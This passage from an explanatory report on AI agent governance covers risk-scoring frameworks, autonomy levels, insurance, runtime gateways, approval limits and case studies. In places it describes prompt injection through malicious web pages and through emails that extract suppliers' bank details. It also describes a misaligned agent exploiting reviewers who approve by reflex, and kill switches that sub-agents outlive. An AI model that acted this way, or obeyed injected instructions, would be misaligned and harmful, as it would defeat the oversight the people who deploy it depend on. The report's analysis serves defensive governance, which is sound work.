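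The first hypothetical agent in the paper compiles research. It clarifies the user's question, plans the work, searches the web and writes a report. Khoo and colleagues count 38 risks that apply to it. The agent's owner sets the threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and 10 risks meet that threshold. One is prompt injection through a malicious website, where the agent mistakes instructions on the page for its own. Khoo and colleagues score this risk 4 for impact, because the effects could spread beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood, because an attacker needs no access to it. The 10 risks lead to 17 controls.

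The other agent builds simple web apps for people who cannot program. It writes and runs the code, then places the app in a staging environment, where people can test it before any public release. Because it can run code, change files and manage system settings, it has more capabilities and 48 applicable risks. Its owner is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3, which 25 of the risks pass.

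| | Threshold of 3 and 4 | Threshold of 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 10 of 38 | Not reported |
| Coding agent | Not reported | 25 of 48 |

Khoo and colleagues attribute the larger number partly to the riskier agent and partly to the lower threshold. But both change at once in the example, so working out how much each contributed would require the two missing figures.

For the research agent, an appendix to the paper partly answers this by giving individual scores. It covers 27 distinct risks, of which nine pass, compared with 38 and ten in the main text. Only three of the ten risks named in the main text are among those nine, and two of the ten have numbers that are not in the 46-risk register. The 48 risks counted for the coding agent are also more than the register contains. The main text most likely uses an earlier, longer version of the register. Khoo and colleagues kept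 the same totals when the paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. The totals therefore illustrate the method but should not serve as benchmarks.

The table applies different thresholds to the 27 published scores.

| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Relevant risks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 (the paper's choice) | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |

Lowering the likelihood threshold from 4 to 3 adds no risks, because no risk with an impact of 3 or more has a likelihood of exactly 3. Raising the impact threshold to 4 removes one risk, the generation of controversial content. Moderate changes in risk appetite therefore have little effect for this agent, and GovTech's three sample rules would give nine, nine and eight relevant risks. The results for the coding agent might be very different, but the paper does not include all of its scores.

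Khoo and colleagues give the scores for one of the coding agent's risks, overwriting or deleting database tables or files. They rate the impact at 3, because the app never leaves staging, and the likelihood at 4, because similar tools have done this. These scores meet the owner's threshold of 3 for each, so the owner has to consider the matching controls, which include keeping recoverable versions of files (Level 0) and requiring approval for destructive changes (Level 1). If the owner raised the impact threshold to 4, they would no longer have to consider these controls, even though the agent hadn't changed. Because the impact score depends on the staging environment, the company would need to score the impact again if it later let the agent work on a live customer database.

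### Evidence from use

GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* also applies the method to an agentic fact checker that GovTech built, scoring 35 risks from an earlier list and keeping six. Scores for the same kind of risk can differ widely between agents, as intended. The risk of toxic or hateful content scores 4 for both impact and likelihood in the research agent, but 1 for impact and 2 for likelihood in the fact checker, because the fact checker is largely for internal use.

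The fact checker also shows how the filter can miss a risk. The team scored the risk of early mistakes spreading through a chain of agents at 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, which put it below the threshold. But when they reviewed the risks that remained after applying the controls, they listed false information spreading through several verification steps as one of the three key ones. They caught it because they looked at the whole system again at the end, and might have missed it if they had considered only the risks that passed the threshold.

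Scoring dozens of risks for every agent takes time. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool in which a language model reads the agent's description or code, proposes scores and explains them. Staff then correct the scores and set the thresholds. In a small internal pilot, participants rated the tool's accuracy at 4.4 out of 5, and all said it cut the time needed by more than half. One participant found that it had missed a capability of their system. The pilot collected users' opinions and did not compare the proposed scores with what later happened to the agents. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

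### Fixed tiers in the TrustX classification

An organisation can also rate the agent as a whole and apply a fixed rule. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose such a method in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which they wrote at the Responsible AI Institute and released in July 2026. It is unrelated to GovTech's ARC. Assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The last column of the table gives illustrative scores for the purchasing agent.

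| Dimension | A score of 1 means | A score of 3 means | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions about one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out transactions | 3 |
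| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user affected | The enterprise or the public affected | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
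| Aggregation risk | No combining of data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 2 |

The method then calculates the average over the *n* dimensions that apply:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

For the purchasing agent this is 24 / 12 = 2.0. Liu and colleagues call their method a weighting formula, but every dimension counts equally in the average. The tier follows from these rules:

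- **Tier 1 (low):** every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2 (medium):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Tier 3 (high):** any score is 3, or the agent is at the highest of five autonomy levels.

The average never changes the tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3. In practice, the highest single score sets the tier unless the autonomy level raises it. The purchasing agent is in Tier 3 because it can carry out payments, whatever its other scores.

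Liu and colleagues argue for this strictness because an average would let enough low-risk properties offset a single high-risk one. Their example is a decision support system that only advises people but uses regulated data. Its average score is 1.42, below the threshold for medium risk, yet the regulated data puts it in Tier 3.

However, the tiers do little to distinguish agents. Liu and colleagues score typical examples of seven kinds of agent, and place four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and can see internal code. The tiers also reflect improvements poorly. If the purchasing company took away its agent's power to pay, the agent's action authority score would fall to 2, but it would stay in Tier 3 as long as it could reach suppliers' systems.

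The example scores also don't always match the definitions. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but score their action authority at 1, which means "read-only or advisory". Their table assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They admit that scoring is subjective and that a classification captures only one moment. They present the seven profiles as illustrations and report no field test, so nobody knows whether different assessors would agree or whether Tier 3 agents cause more harm than lower-tier agents.

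Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic oversight and audit logs, and Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may require the board's approval. The company can adjust GovTech's threshold to its risk appetite, but it cannot adjust the boundaries between TrustX's tiers. It could still use TrustX for a quick first look at all its agents, then choose controls for those in the upper tiers from GovTech's longer list.

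### Autonomy as a setting

Both methods take the agent's design as given, but the company can also change the design. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the source of TrustX's autonomy levels, Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat this as a deliberate design choice and, like IMDA, separate it from what the agent can do. A simple calculator agent, for example, has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

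They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the purchasing agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A buyer runs the purchase and asks the agent to summarise quotations |
| 2 | Collaborator | The buyer and the agent share the work, and the buyer can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the purchase but asks the buyer about preferences, such as price or speed |
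| 4 | Approver | The agent buys alone and stops only when it is blocked or needs approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the buyer can only read the log or switch it off |

The company's $10,000 approval limit puts the agent at level 4. If the company wanted less risk, it could move the agent to level 3, where a buyer would help choose the supplier, or to level 2, where a buyer could correct an order before it went out. It could also set levels by task, such as level 4 for office supplies and level 2 for a new supplier. Each step down takes more of the buyers' time. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions.

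A lower level gives little protection if reviewers approve everything by reflex, and Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could exploit this. They compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so. The risks are similar if the user simply approves. TrustX would still put any level 5 agent in Tier 3 but treat level 4 as medium risk. The company should therefore lower the likelihood score for an approval step only after checking that its reviewers reject bad payments.

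So that others can rely on an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The certificate would need renewal if any of these changed. They also sketch a test in which the agent first works alone and then gets more and more help until it succeeds often enough. This would show how much human involvement the agent needs to do the job well, although a company might want more for safety.

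### Weaknesses of scoring

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they show order but not distance. On GovTech's scale, for example, a loss of $800,000 has an impact score of 4 and a loss of $8,000 scores 2, though the first is 100 times as large. Multiplying such scores can therefore mislead, yet GovTech's guide for developers does so, keeping only risks whose product is higher than 9. That rule keeps a risk scored 5 and 2 but drops one scored 3 and 3. The paper's rule, which requires at least 3 on each score, would drop the first and keep the second. A company should choose one rule and, for its largest risks, also estimate losses in dollars.

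The scores are also matters of judgement. In the appendix on the research agent, Khoo and colleagues give the inability to trace the agent's decisions an impact of 1 in one place and 2 in another. They rate poor alignment as low-impact because a person checks the agent's outputs, but rate bad specialist advice as high-impact because users are likely to trust it. Each rating could be reasonable alone, but they rest on different assumptions about users. Having two people score each risk separately and discuss the differences would expose such assumptions. Where tests have measured how often an agent misbehaves, the company should use that rate instead of guessing the likelihood.

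When staff score a risk with its controls already in place, they can overlook the need for those controls. Khoo and colleagues give the use of an untrustworthy language model a likelihood of 1 because the research agent uses a model from a trusted provider, which puts the risk below the threshold for relevance. But using only trusted providers is a Level 0 control for that risk. If only relevant risks require controls, that control drops off the list, and a team could later switch to a cheaper, unvetted model without breaking any rule. Scoring each risk first without its controls would avoid this.

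A firm can also raise its threshold to avoid work. Moving the research agent's threshold from 3 and 4 to 4 and 5 would cut its relevant risks from nine to four, with no change to the agent. Khoo and colleagues accept that some enterprises will set higher thresholds to keep the number small. This is fine if the board has knowingly accepted more risk, but it is harder to defend when a project team raises the threshold a week before launch. The team could get the same result less visibly by scoring a likelihood as 3 instead of 4.

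One remedy is to make some controls mandatory regardless of the scores. Khoo and colleagues call Level 0 controls fundamental requirements and describe the component and design elements as a minimum standard for all agents. But in their research example they select controls only for the risks that pass the threshold, so it is unclear whether the minimum still applies when the threshold is high. The purchasing company could settle this by requiring every Level 0 control that applies to an agent's components, design or capabilities. This would cost more, particularly for simple agents, and a team could still ask for an exception in writing.

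Under the framework, developers declare an agent's capabilities, risks and controls, and a central governance team validates and audits those declarations. The team could check the scores by comparing similar agents and questioning any project whose scores always fall just below the threshold. The risk committee should set that threshold before anyone scores the agent. Because the reviewers work for the same company as the developers, the company may also want an outside assessor for its most dangerous agents.

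Neither remedy helps much when risks combine. Staff score each risk separately, although Khoo and colleagues list interactions between capabilities among the common residual risks. Suppose the purchasing agent can read emails from strangers, look up suppliers' bank details and send messages. Staff might score each ability as a modest risk, but together they let an outsider ask the agent for the bank details and receive them. Many small risks can also add up. The paper's threshold screens out 18 of the research agent's 27 published risks. If each of those 18 had an independent 5% chance of occurring in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

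The company can respond by setting some limits for the agent as a whole. Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape* describes a Berkeley framework for agents that recommends separate tolerances for the cumulative risk of many low-risk actions and for failures that several systems share. The framework also recommends several warning tiers below the intolerable level, to give people time to react. For the purchasing agent, the company could start an investigation when payments reach $15,000 in a day and block them at the existing cap of $20,000. Someone should also work through a few plausible chains of events before launch, as the fact checker's team did when it considered what could still go wrong.

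The most serious objection is that the firm chooses the threshold even for harm to people outside it, which GovTech's impact scale includes. For example, a firm might score the harm from a recruitment agent that wrongly rejects applicants as minor and reversible, with an impact of 3. Under the aggressive sample rule, that risk would not be relevant and the applicants would have no say, though the firm's legal duties apply whatever the score. A firm can reduce this problem by scoring harm to outsiders separately and applying the conservative rule to it, even if it takes more risk with its own money.

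A named risk owner should sign a statement of the residual risk. For the purchasing agent, the head of purchasing might accept an expected loss of $2,000 a year from forged invoices, with a worst case of $20,000, until the agent's model, tools or permissions next change. Signing makes a person think about the figures and gives auditors someone to ask, though it does not make the agent safer. It does little to protect outsiders, such as a supplier whose bank details leak. Someone with no stake in the agent's savings should sign off on risks to outsiders, and the company should be able to compensate those it harms.

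### Insurance for what remains

Insurance can provide some of that compensation and also cover the company's own losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines how far insurers can take on the risks of agents. It distinguishes losses to the company's own money, data or operations from legal liability to customers and others. A company that deploys agents may need cover for both.

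Companies often cannot tell whether their insurance covers losses caused by AI agents. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent coverage", in which an ordinary policy neither names the risk nor excludes it. If an agent pays a forged invoice, the company and its insurer might disagree about whether a cyber policy covers the loss. Insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI, which makes coverage clearer but leaves companies with more of the risk. Policies that explicitly cover AI exist, but they are new and inconsistent.

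Pricing is also difficult because insurers normally estimate future losses from past ones, and agents change so quickly that the records go out of date. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to base premiums partly on tests of the particular agent, its safeguards and the sector in which it works. The purchasing company's approval step and daily cap could then lower its premium as well as its expected losses. They think insurers could offer explicit cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry builds shared incident data, standards and testing methods.

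Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. For now, they advise insurers to consider excluding losses caused by failures at a model supplier. That exclusion would remove much of the protection the purchasing company most needs. The company can afford to lose $20,000 through one agent, and a policy for that amount might not be worth the premium. It would want cover for the $1 million it could lose if a flaw in a shared model affected all fifty agents, but the insurer might refuse that claim.

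Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Larger events, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, would need government support or other special arrangements. Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to struggle with the criminal misuse of AI, as they have with cyber crime.

Many of the people behind these proposals would gain from a larger insurance market. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for insurers and brokers. This is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts of demand, but less so about the limits they describe, because they have little incentive to exaggerate those.

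Before relying on insurance, the purchasing company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover a payment an agent makes by mistake or through fraud, and whether they exclude failures of the underlying model. It should also ask which logs it would need for a claim, since Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a technical investigation before settling large claims. If the insurer excludes the shared-model failure, the $1 million loss stays in the company's risk register, and someone must reduce, avoid or accept that risk.

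## Building the controls into running systems

The register entry for the purchasing agent lists an approval step and a daily cap, but neither protects the company until software enforces it. Koch and Wellbrock found in *Beyond Task Success* that official standards do not specify where engineers should put the checks, and that evaluations of an agent's performance do not fill this gap. They also found that neither standards nor evaluations specify which record would prove that a check took place.

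### Turning a written limit into a rule

To enforce "a person approves any payment above $10,000", an engineer needs to know which event sets off the check, which figures it uses and what happens next. Let *p* be the payment the agent proposes, and *u* the total it has paid without approval in the past 24 hours. The company's two limits then become three instructions:

- If *p* is above $10,000, hold the payment until a person approves it.
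- If *p* is $10,000 or less but *u* + *p* is above $20,000, block it.
- Otherwise, pay.

If twenty forged invoices for $10,000 arrived overnight, the agent would pay two and the software would block the rest. Writing the rule also means settling points the policy left open. In this example, payments that a person has approved do not count towards the cap, because otherwise a legitimate $25,000 order could never go through. The cap covers any 24-hour period rather than a calendar day, because otherwise a forger could take $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after.

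*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats such a rule as a function of up to four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes next, and a shared record of the organisation's state. If a rule depends only on identity, such as a requirement that every agent have a named owner, software can check it once, before the task starts. The approval limit depends on the proposed payment, so software must check it for each payment. The cap also depends on a running total, so a permission granted at launch cannot enforce it. If the total is kept in the shared record, the company can count a sub-agent's payments towards the same cap.

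### Deciding where each check belongs

Some requirements cannot become rules of this kind. Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions for sorting them:

- **Observability (O):** can the system see the event before or as it happens?
- **Decidability (D):** is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- **Timeliness (T):** can the system step in early enough to reduce the risk without ruining the task?
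- **Attestability (A):** could someone reconstruct afterwards what happened?

A requirement suits an automatic check before the action if O, D and T all hold. If one of them fails but A holds, the organisation should rely mainly on later audit. If D fails because people disagree about what the rule means, a person has to judge. If the system can neither observe the event nor reconstruct it, the organisation can address the requirement only through the agent's design or the choice of vendor.

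Koch and Wellbrock apply the test to a procurement agent much like the one in our example.

| Requirement | Where the control belongs |
|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | Software checks the list just before the order goes out |
| Large purchases need approval | Software holds the purchase, and auditors later check the approval record |
| The agent reaches only purchasing systems | Its credentials exclude everything else, and a log records refused attempts |
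| The ranking of suppliers is fair | People review it periodically |
| Someone can trace every action | Software keeps the records, and auditors reconstruct a sample |

A check in the wrong place can fail even when the rule is right. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, an agent relies on an outdated supplier record and sends a normal-looking order to a company that is no longer approved, because nothing checks the list when the order is sent. In another, a blanket ban on unlisted suppliers stops a legitimate emergency purchase. They based the test on their literature review, without new experiments, and acknowledge that two people might place the same requirement differently.

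### AAGATE: one gateway for every outside action

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) assigns existing security methods to the functions of the NIST framework. Map uses a threat-modelling method that divides the system into seven layers. Measure uses a vulnerability score, which feeds a decision tree that selects a response. Manage uses a guide to attacking one's own agents. Signed software, verified identities and protected logs support Govern.

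The most useful part for the purchasing company is the Tool-Gateway. To use an outside service, a database or a file, an agent sends the gateway a request. The gateway checks the request against rate limits and a list of permitted actions, carries it out if it passes, and logs the request and the response. Network rules block every other route out, so the agent cannot contact the bank directly. The company could install its payment rules in the gateway once for all fifty agents, but a fault in the gateway would then affect all fifty.

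A second model examines the plans of high-risk agents, and a controller can cut off an agent's outside access after a critical alert. In one example, a high-risk agent's misuse of a tool scores 8.7, so the controller isolates the agent and revokes its credentials. A suspicious software component scores 5.0, so it is only tracked and patched, and its owner is notified.

AAGATE uses a language model to translate laws and company policies into code. The gateway would enforce a mistranslated limit as consistently as a correct one, so someone has to read and test the code. Huang and colleagues make the security team responsible for this and the privacy function accountable for it. Executives are accountable for the risk tiers and acceptance criteria, so the people who set risk appetite also choose the limits.

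Huang and colleagues built a minimal open-source version and show screenshots of it. They report no measurements, so the "millisecond kill-switch" they describe remains a design goal.

### The three-pillar framework: authority that grows with evidence

An AAGATE-style gateway enforces whatever limits it receives. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) focuses on how those limits should change over time. Its pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. In practice, the system records what the agent does, links each decision to an agent or a person, and applies rules about when a person must step in.

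The agent moves through four stages, similar to the progressive deployment in official guidance. At first it only makes recommendations. Next it shares planning and execution with people, then carries out limited tasks alone under review, and finally works more independently within enforced policies. Monitoring and the ability to reverse an action stay in place throughout.

Cheng and colleagues divide the rules into hard and soft ones. If an action breaks a hard rule, such as a limit on payments, the system blocks it or sends it to a person. Breaking a soft rule produces a warning, which the system may combine with a language model's assessment of the context. The purchasing company could make its $10,000 limit a hard rule and use a soft rule to flag an unusually high price from a familiar supplier.

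The framework requires demonstrated reliability before each promotion but sets no numerical threshold. As a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* error-free actions, an organisation can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. So 300 correct payments would support a claim of less than 1% errors, and a claim of less than 0.1% would require 3,000. This assumes that the payments are independent and that somebody would have noticed an error. An error-free record is also weak evidence of resistance to fraud, because a forger can choose a kind of invoice the agent has never seen.

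*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes a related design that puts human approval in a separate component outside the agents' applications, so that several agents could share one approval service. Cheng and Cheng illustrate the framework with activity records and an approval screen from a customer-service email agent, but have not validated it in production or compared it with alternatives.

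### CAGE-1: proof before deployment

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) adds a way to test whether such controls work before a company relies on them. Evaluators score an agent from 0 to 4 on twelve dimensions, including authority, tool safety and behaviour when something fails. A control scores 2 if it exists mainly in documents, 3 if software enforces it, and 4 if the organisation also monitors it and can replay its decisions. Before launch, an agent should score at least 3 on every high-risk dimension.

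In Sure's main example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must keep the instruction from reaching the bank. It then writes a receipt that records the requester's authority, the policy version and the reason for holding the payment. Evaluators add the missing approval and repeat the request, which should now succeed. Without this second run, a system that blocked every payment would pass the test.

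Evaluators also record the residual risk, and the organisation then decides whether to approve, restrict or reject the agent. The head of purchasing could attach that decision to the register entry. CAGE-1 is an evaluation method, not a working product, and its cases are invented. In the finance example, the tool safety score rises from 1 to 4 once the controls are in place, but this only illustrates how the scoring works and is not a measured result.

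### The objection to periodic review

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a post from March 2026, criticises a University of California, Berkeley profile that extends the NIST framework to agents. According to the post, the profile recommends a human checkpoint when an agent has worked unsupervised for a certain time, made a certain number of calls to other software or received a request outside its scope. The post argues that an agent may search, decide, delegate and act within a single run, so it has already made the important decisions when a threshold triggers a review. Emergency shutdown has a similar weakness, since stopping one agent does not stop the sub-agents it has started. The post recommends that a person authorise sensitive actions in advance, backed by limits on spending and frequency.

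The objection is sound for payments. If a buyer reviewed its purchasing agent after every hundred calls, the agent could pay several forged invoices between reviews. A test in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) supports the general point. Pathak and Jain built a five-agent online shop and deliberately introduced violations, such as sending EU customers' data to the wrong country.

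| System | Violations prevented |
|---|---|
| Monitoring dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% |
| Checks on each agent separately | 78.8% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% |
| Pathak and Jain's own system | 98.3% |

The dashboard took about 15 seconds to detect a violation, and by then the data had usually gone. Separate checks missed data that passed through two permitted handovers before reaching a forbidden place. The violations were synthetic, and the competing systems lacked the cross-agent history that Pathak and Jain's system had, so the ranking favours their design. These limitations probably do not explain the dashboard's poor result, because an alert sent after a transfer cannot undo it.

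Some agent actions include a step where a checkpoint could fit, such as a payment request. The Stanford post goes too far in denying this, since its own approval gate needs such a step. A checkpoint that responds to an out-of-scope request could also come before the action. Periodic review is still necessary for problems that no single action reveals, such as a gradual drift towards one expensive supplier. The post promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy, without evidence of how well they work.

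### What prior approval costs

A company could meet the objection by having a person approve everything, but the work would soon become unmanageable. Suppose its agents take 2,000 actions a day, 5% of them need approval, and each approval takes three minutes:

2,000 × 5% × 3 minutes = 300 minutes = 5 hours a day

All these figures are illustrative. The share depends largely on risk appetite. A cautious organisation, such as a hospital, might require approval for every payment, new supplier and change to an order. A permissive one, such as a startup, might require it only for large payments and new suppliers. The table uses the same three minutes as before and the $60 an hour from the register entry.

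| | Cautious | Middle | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share needing approval | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Approvals a day | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| Review time a day | 20 hours | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Cost over 250 working days | $300,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 |

Moving from 1% to 5% costs $60,000 a year. If reviewers caught every harmful action, the change would break even once the extra approvals covered actions that would otherwise cause $60,000 in losses a year. However, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among routine requests from a coding agent, and only 13.6% of them stopped it. At that rate, the extra approvals would have to cover actions that would otherwise cause about $440,000 in losses a year ($60,000 ÷ 0.136).

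Buyers checking invoices may do better than testers with no stake in the project. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The decline in testers' attention may carry over better to buyers. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. One buyer has time for 100 approvals in a day, but may stop reading them properly well before the last.

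This is why *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study without human participants, treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource. A reviewer who sees five requests may protect the company better than one who sees three hundred. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If the company set the maximum at fifty requests a day, the middle case would need two reviewers and the cautious case would need eight.

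Rules that always allow or always block an action reduce the number of approval requests, but people seem reluctant to write them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. Some approved each action separately, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Setting rules in advance cut requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of actions beyond the agent's task that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower in that group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. A cautious company may therefore gain more from a few bans, such as one on changing suppliers' bank details, than from a long list of actions that need approval.

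Software can also send too many actions to people for review. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person. It was tested on 150 invented cases grounded in EU and Austrian law, which two people had judged independently. The system never allowed an action they would have stopped, but it sent a reviewer 30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed. Two established rule engines, OPA and Cedar, produced the same results, so the company may be able to use software it already owns. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human judgements in all but four cases and allowed nothing unsafe. But its decisions are harder to reproduce, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues keep language models out of the final decision. They suggest reducing needless reviews with more specific policies and better evidence, without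 changing the bans.

### Returning the records to the risk register

Each check produces a record, and the records can show whether the figures in the register were right. For any action with outside consequences, Koch and Wellbrock would keep at least:

- the agent's identity and the authority it acted under
- the policy version and the decision
- the budget, supplier list or other data as they stood at the time
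- the exact action, including the amount and recipient
- any approval or exception
- the reference number in the outside system, such as the purchase order
- a link to the full log

A risk committee cannot read thousands of these, but it could receive three indicators each quarter.

| Indicator | What to count | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | Actions each rule stopped, per 1,000 attempted | Revise the likelihood, or rewrite a rule that mostly stops legitimate work |
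| Overridden approvals | Actions that went ahead after someone set aside a block or a required approval | Revise the residual risk, and ask who allowed the exceptions and why |
| Agents without an owner | Active agents whose owner has left or never existed | Assign an owner or suspend the agent |

The first two indicators come from the system's logs, and the third comes from an inventory. Microsoft's agent registry, for example, identifies agents whose creators have left the organisation. The target for the third indicator should be zero, because nobody is accountable for the residual risk of an agent without an owner.

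The other two need more interpretation. If the software blocked nothing all quarter, either nobody attempted a forbidden payment or the check was not working. A low number of overrides is equally ambiguous, so Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Suppose the software blocks three forged invoices in six months, which suggests six attempts a year. A test with planted forgeries then shows that one in ten gets through. The company should expect 0.6 successful frauds a year, each costing up to the $20,000 cap, for an expected annual loss of up to $12,000. This is above both the $2,000 residual risk recorded in the register and the $5,000 target, so the head of purchasing would have to improve the check, lower the cap or ask for a higher target.

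Old records can also help when the company wants to change a limit. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose running past cases through new rules before switching them on, and listing every decision that would change. If the finance director wanted to raise the approval limit from $10,000 to $25,000, the company could rerun last year's payments and count how many of the 300 approvals would no longer be needed. It could also check whether any payments that buyers rejected would have gone through.

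## What organisations report: case studies and surveys

Until the agent has run for a while, the head of purchasing can't use its logs to correct the risk register, so the company has to rely on what other organisations say they have done. Some have published case studies of a single deployment, and many more have answered surveys about their controls.

### Four case studies from Singapore's framework

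The May 2026 update of Singapore's framework includes accounts from companies and public agencies that use agents. These organisations volunteer their accounts, and IMDA asks for examples that demonstrate one of the framework's four dimensions. A company whose agent had lost money would have little reason to take part, so the collection probably overrepresents successes.

The four cases below differ widely in how much the agent may do alone.

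| Organisation | The agent's task | What it may do without approval | Existing process around it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCBC, a bank | Draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth | Extract figures, draft and check text | Review by relationship managers and compliance staff | None reported |
| Dayos, a software company | Handle internal IT requests | Close routine requests once the employee confirms | IT tickets and engineers' sign-off | $121,000 a year saved on licences |
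| GovTech, a government agency | Write and run code | Some commands inside a sandbox | Staged software rollout and security testing | None reported |
| Tencent, a technology company | Plan, write, test and deploy code | Read files, plus whatever a project's settings allow | Permission settings for each coding project | None reported |

OCBC is the most cautious. Staff at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, have to establish where a client's money came from, using tax filings, company reports and property documents. Agents now extract the information and draft the memos. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they don't make decisions about credit or about accepting the client. A person checks the work after the agents have assessed the income documents, and a person still gives the final approval, as before, but the drafting is faster. The remaining risk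 is that a reviewer who reads a fluent memo may not notice that it leaves out one of the client's companies, so someone should still compare a sample of memos with the original documents.

Dayos replaced its ticketing software with an agent built on its own product. Dayos first scored every type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to a tier.

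| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | The agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the request with the employee; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | None |

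Dayos justifies the freedom in Tier 1 by pointing out that every action there is reversible, but a reversible action can have irreversible consequences. If an impostor asks for an employee's password to be reset, the impostor is the only person who confirms the action. The company can change the password again, but it cannot take back any files the impostor copied in the meantime. The tiers also need a sharper boundary, because access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, yet granting access often means changing a permission. A company that copies the scheme should write down which kinds of access count as routine.

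The switch took 45 days. The $121,000 is what Dayos no longer pays for the old software. Dayos does not subtract the agent's running costs from that figure or report how many requests the agent got wrong.

GovTech rolled out coding agents in phases. It gave its staff Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. GovTech also blocked connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools. Meanwhile, it worked on central logging and tried out a list of approved MCP servers, and testers attacked these safeguards to test them. The second phase, which was just beginning when the framework came out, extends access to other agencies and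 later to contractors.

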